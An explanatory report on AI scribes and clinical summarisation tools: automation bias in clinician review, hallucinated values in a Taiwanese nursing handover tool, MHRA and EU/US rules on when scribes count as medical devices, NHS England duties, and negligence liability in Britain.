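*How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York in which residents, who are doctors in training, worked with AI and physician-written summaries for 100 general medicine admissions. The residents edited a smaller share of the AI text, but the senior physicians who then reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the ones that had started as AI drafts. This is less direct evidence about clinician review than a test that planted known errors in AI drafts and counted how many the reviewers corrected.

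The likely explanation is automation bias, the tendency to trust polished output from a machine and overlook its mistakes. Fluent text gives readers few reasons to stop and check it. However, the pilot doesn't provide a catch rate, and the senior physicians may have checked notes more closely when they knew or guessed that the AI had written them.

The number of faulty notes that enter the record depends heavily on how often clinicians catch the errors. Fox and colleagues found a verified failure in 31.3% of scribe notes before any clinician had edited them. If clinicians fully corrected 80% of the notes with failures, about 63 of every 1,000 scribe notes would still enter the record with a failure. If they corrected half, about 157 would.

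Time is the main obstacle to a thorough check. The summaries in the seven-hospital study had about 60 statements each, so checking a whole summary against the record would take ten minutes at ten seconds a statement. That is more than three times the largest time saving in the Stanford pilot, so a doctor who saves time with such a tool has probably not checked every statement.

In the seven-hospital study, 45.9% of the clinicians asked felt comfortable relying on the tool with little verification. That seems alarmingly high, given that the summaries averaged seven flagged statements each, though Yesil Science takes it as a sign of scepticism because it is less than half.

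How well a clinician can review a draft also depends on what they already know about the patient. A GP who has just seen the patient can compare the note with memory, but a hospital doctor reading a summary of a three-week stay may never have met them. The Stanford physician who praised the summaries found them most helpful for complex patients whom she met shortly before discharge, but a doctor is least able to spot mistakes about those patients. Omissions are even harder to spot, and other Stanford clinicians confirmed far more of them once software suggested what might be missing.

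Clinician review could also get weaker over time. According to a review described in the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*, scribes may deprive clinicians of chances to learn clinical reasoning. Writing a note forces a trainee to decide what matters, and someone who has rarely done so may be worse at noticing what a draft left out. This worry is plausible, but there is not yet evidence for it.

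Some hospitals have decided that review is not enough. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool for several hospitals in Taiwan that helps nurses write notes for the next shift. In development and testing, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. The developers told the model not to add values and required a nurse to check and confirm every note. They still judged the risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and had the software display the recorded values directly. They kept the model for summarising radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable.

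Using ordinary software to copy values from the record is a better solution than asking nurses to be more careful. A temperature copied this way can't be hallucinated, and the nurse has less to check. The method works for anything the record already stores as a number or a code, such as doses, allergies and dates, but not for a patient's description of pain.

### When a scribe counts as a medical device

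In Great Britain, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose, prevent, monitor or treat disease, or do something similar. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, gives nine examples of how this definition applies to scribes. The table shows six of them.

| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
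| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named in the consultation | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record for a clinician to review | No |
| Summarises a consultation, but the manufacturer advertises that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Adds suggested diagnoses or treatments to the summary | Yes |
| Saves notes without review and orders tests by itself | Yes |

The first and fourth products differ only in their advertising. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that similar tools could face different rules because of how companies market them, and that responsibility will fall on individual clinicians and hospital trusts. The objection has some force, because a wrong dose in a summary is just as dangerous however the company advertises the product. But the MHRA's approach does stop a company from claiming medical benefits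 while avoiding the rules. A disclaimer that the product is not for diagnosis doesn't exempt it if the company implies otherwise elsewhere.

Hallucinations don't by themselves change a product's regulatory status. If a scribe meant only to summarise invents a diagnosis, the MHRA treats the diagnosis as an unintended output, not a new purpose. It still expects manufacturers to reduce the risk, first through design and other protections, and only then through warnings. The Taiwanese developers followed the same order when they took vital signs away from the model.

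The guidance covers voice products, but the definition it uses applies to all software. A chatbot sold to help doctors reach a diagnosis would therefore be a medical device, while one sold as a general writing assistant probably would not, even if doctors used it for diagnosis.

Under the EU's medical device regulation of 2017, which also applies in Northern Ireland, whether software counts as a device also depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose. The regulation placed software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, where an outside body must certify the product. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded administrative software from the definition of a device. It also excluded some software that advises clinicians, provided that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The second exemption does not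 cover chatbots that advise patients.

### What evidence hospitals must ask for

English hospitals have duties even when an AI scribe is not a medical device. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells them to obtain the supplier's evidence on errors and omissions, including validation by clinicians, and a safety case under the DCB0129 standard. The hospital then has to write its own safety case under a companion standard, DCB0160. Once the scribe is in use, the hospital should audit notes and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

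NHS England also keeps a register of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves. NHS England makes only preliminary checks that they have completed the requirements and does not endorse any of them, so being on the register is not evidence of a low error rate.

Otherwise, the rules rely mainly on review. On the day the MHRA published its guidance, the two bodies wrote jointly to health service leaders. Their letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), makes users responsible for reviewing and approving anything a scribe produces before they rely on it for a patient's care. It also tells boards to consider automation bias and to secure contracts that let them audit a product and respond when its model changes. Requiring hospitals to measure how many errors their clinicians catch would be useful, since the rules depend on clinicians catching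 them.

### Who is liable

A patient harmed by a hallucination in a signed note will probably sue the hospital. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, considers claims against NHS organisations far more likely than claims against developers. A trust or GP practice has a non-delegable duty of care, so it can't pass responsibility for a patient to a supplier. It can still try to recover its costs from the supplier, so their contract matters. Product liability law may also apply to the manufacturer.

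Courts would judge the clinician by the ordinary negligence test from the case *Bolam*, under which a clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of fellow professionals would have acted in the same way. A later case, *Bolitho*, allows a court to reject professional opinion that doesn't withstand logical analysis. *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co's reading of new guidance from a group of legal experts, concludes that *Bolam* still applies when AI is involved.

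It is hard to predict how the test would apply to a doctor who skimmed an AI-drafted note. If most doctors skim AI drafts, a defendant could argue that this is accepted practice. A court might find that relying on an unread draft is illogical when the health service has warned everyone that drafts contain errors. NHS Resolution acknowledges that no relevant case has yet clarified the law. It advises hospitals to record which version of a tool they used and why clinicians followed or overrode its recommendations, because these details could decide a claim years later.

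According to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*, the Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors facing claims, says doctors should not automatically be liable when a tool that someone else developed or supplied contributes to harm. This seems fair for errors that no reasonable review would find, such as a fact missing from the summary of a patient the doctor has never met. It is less persuasive when a note records a physical examination that the doctor knows never took place.

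The British rules may soon change. In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published recommendations for a new framework, and the government has promised to respond separately. One proposal is to authorise new AI models in stages, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to the plates on learner drivers' cars.
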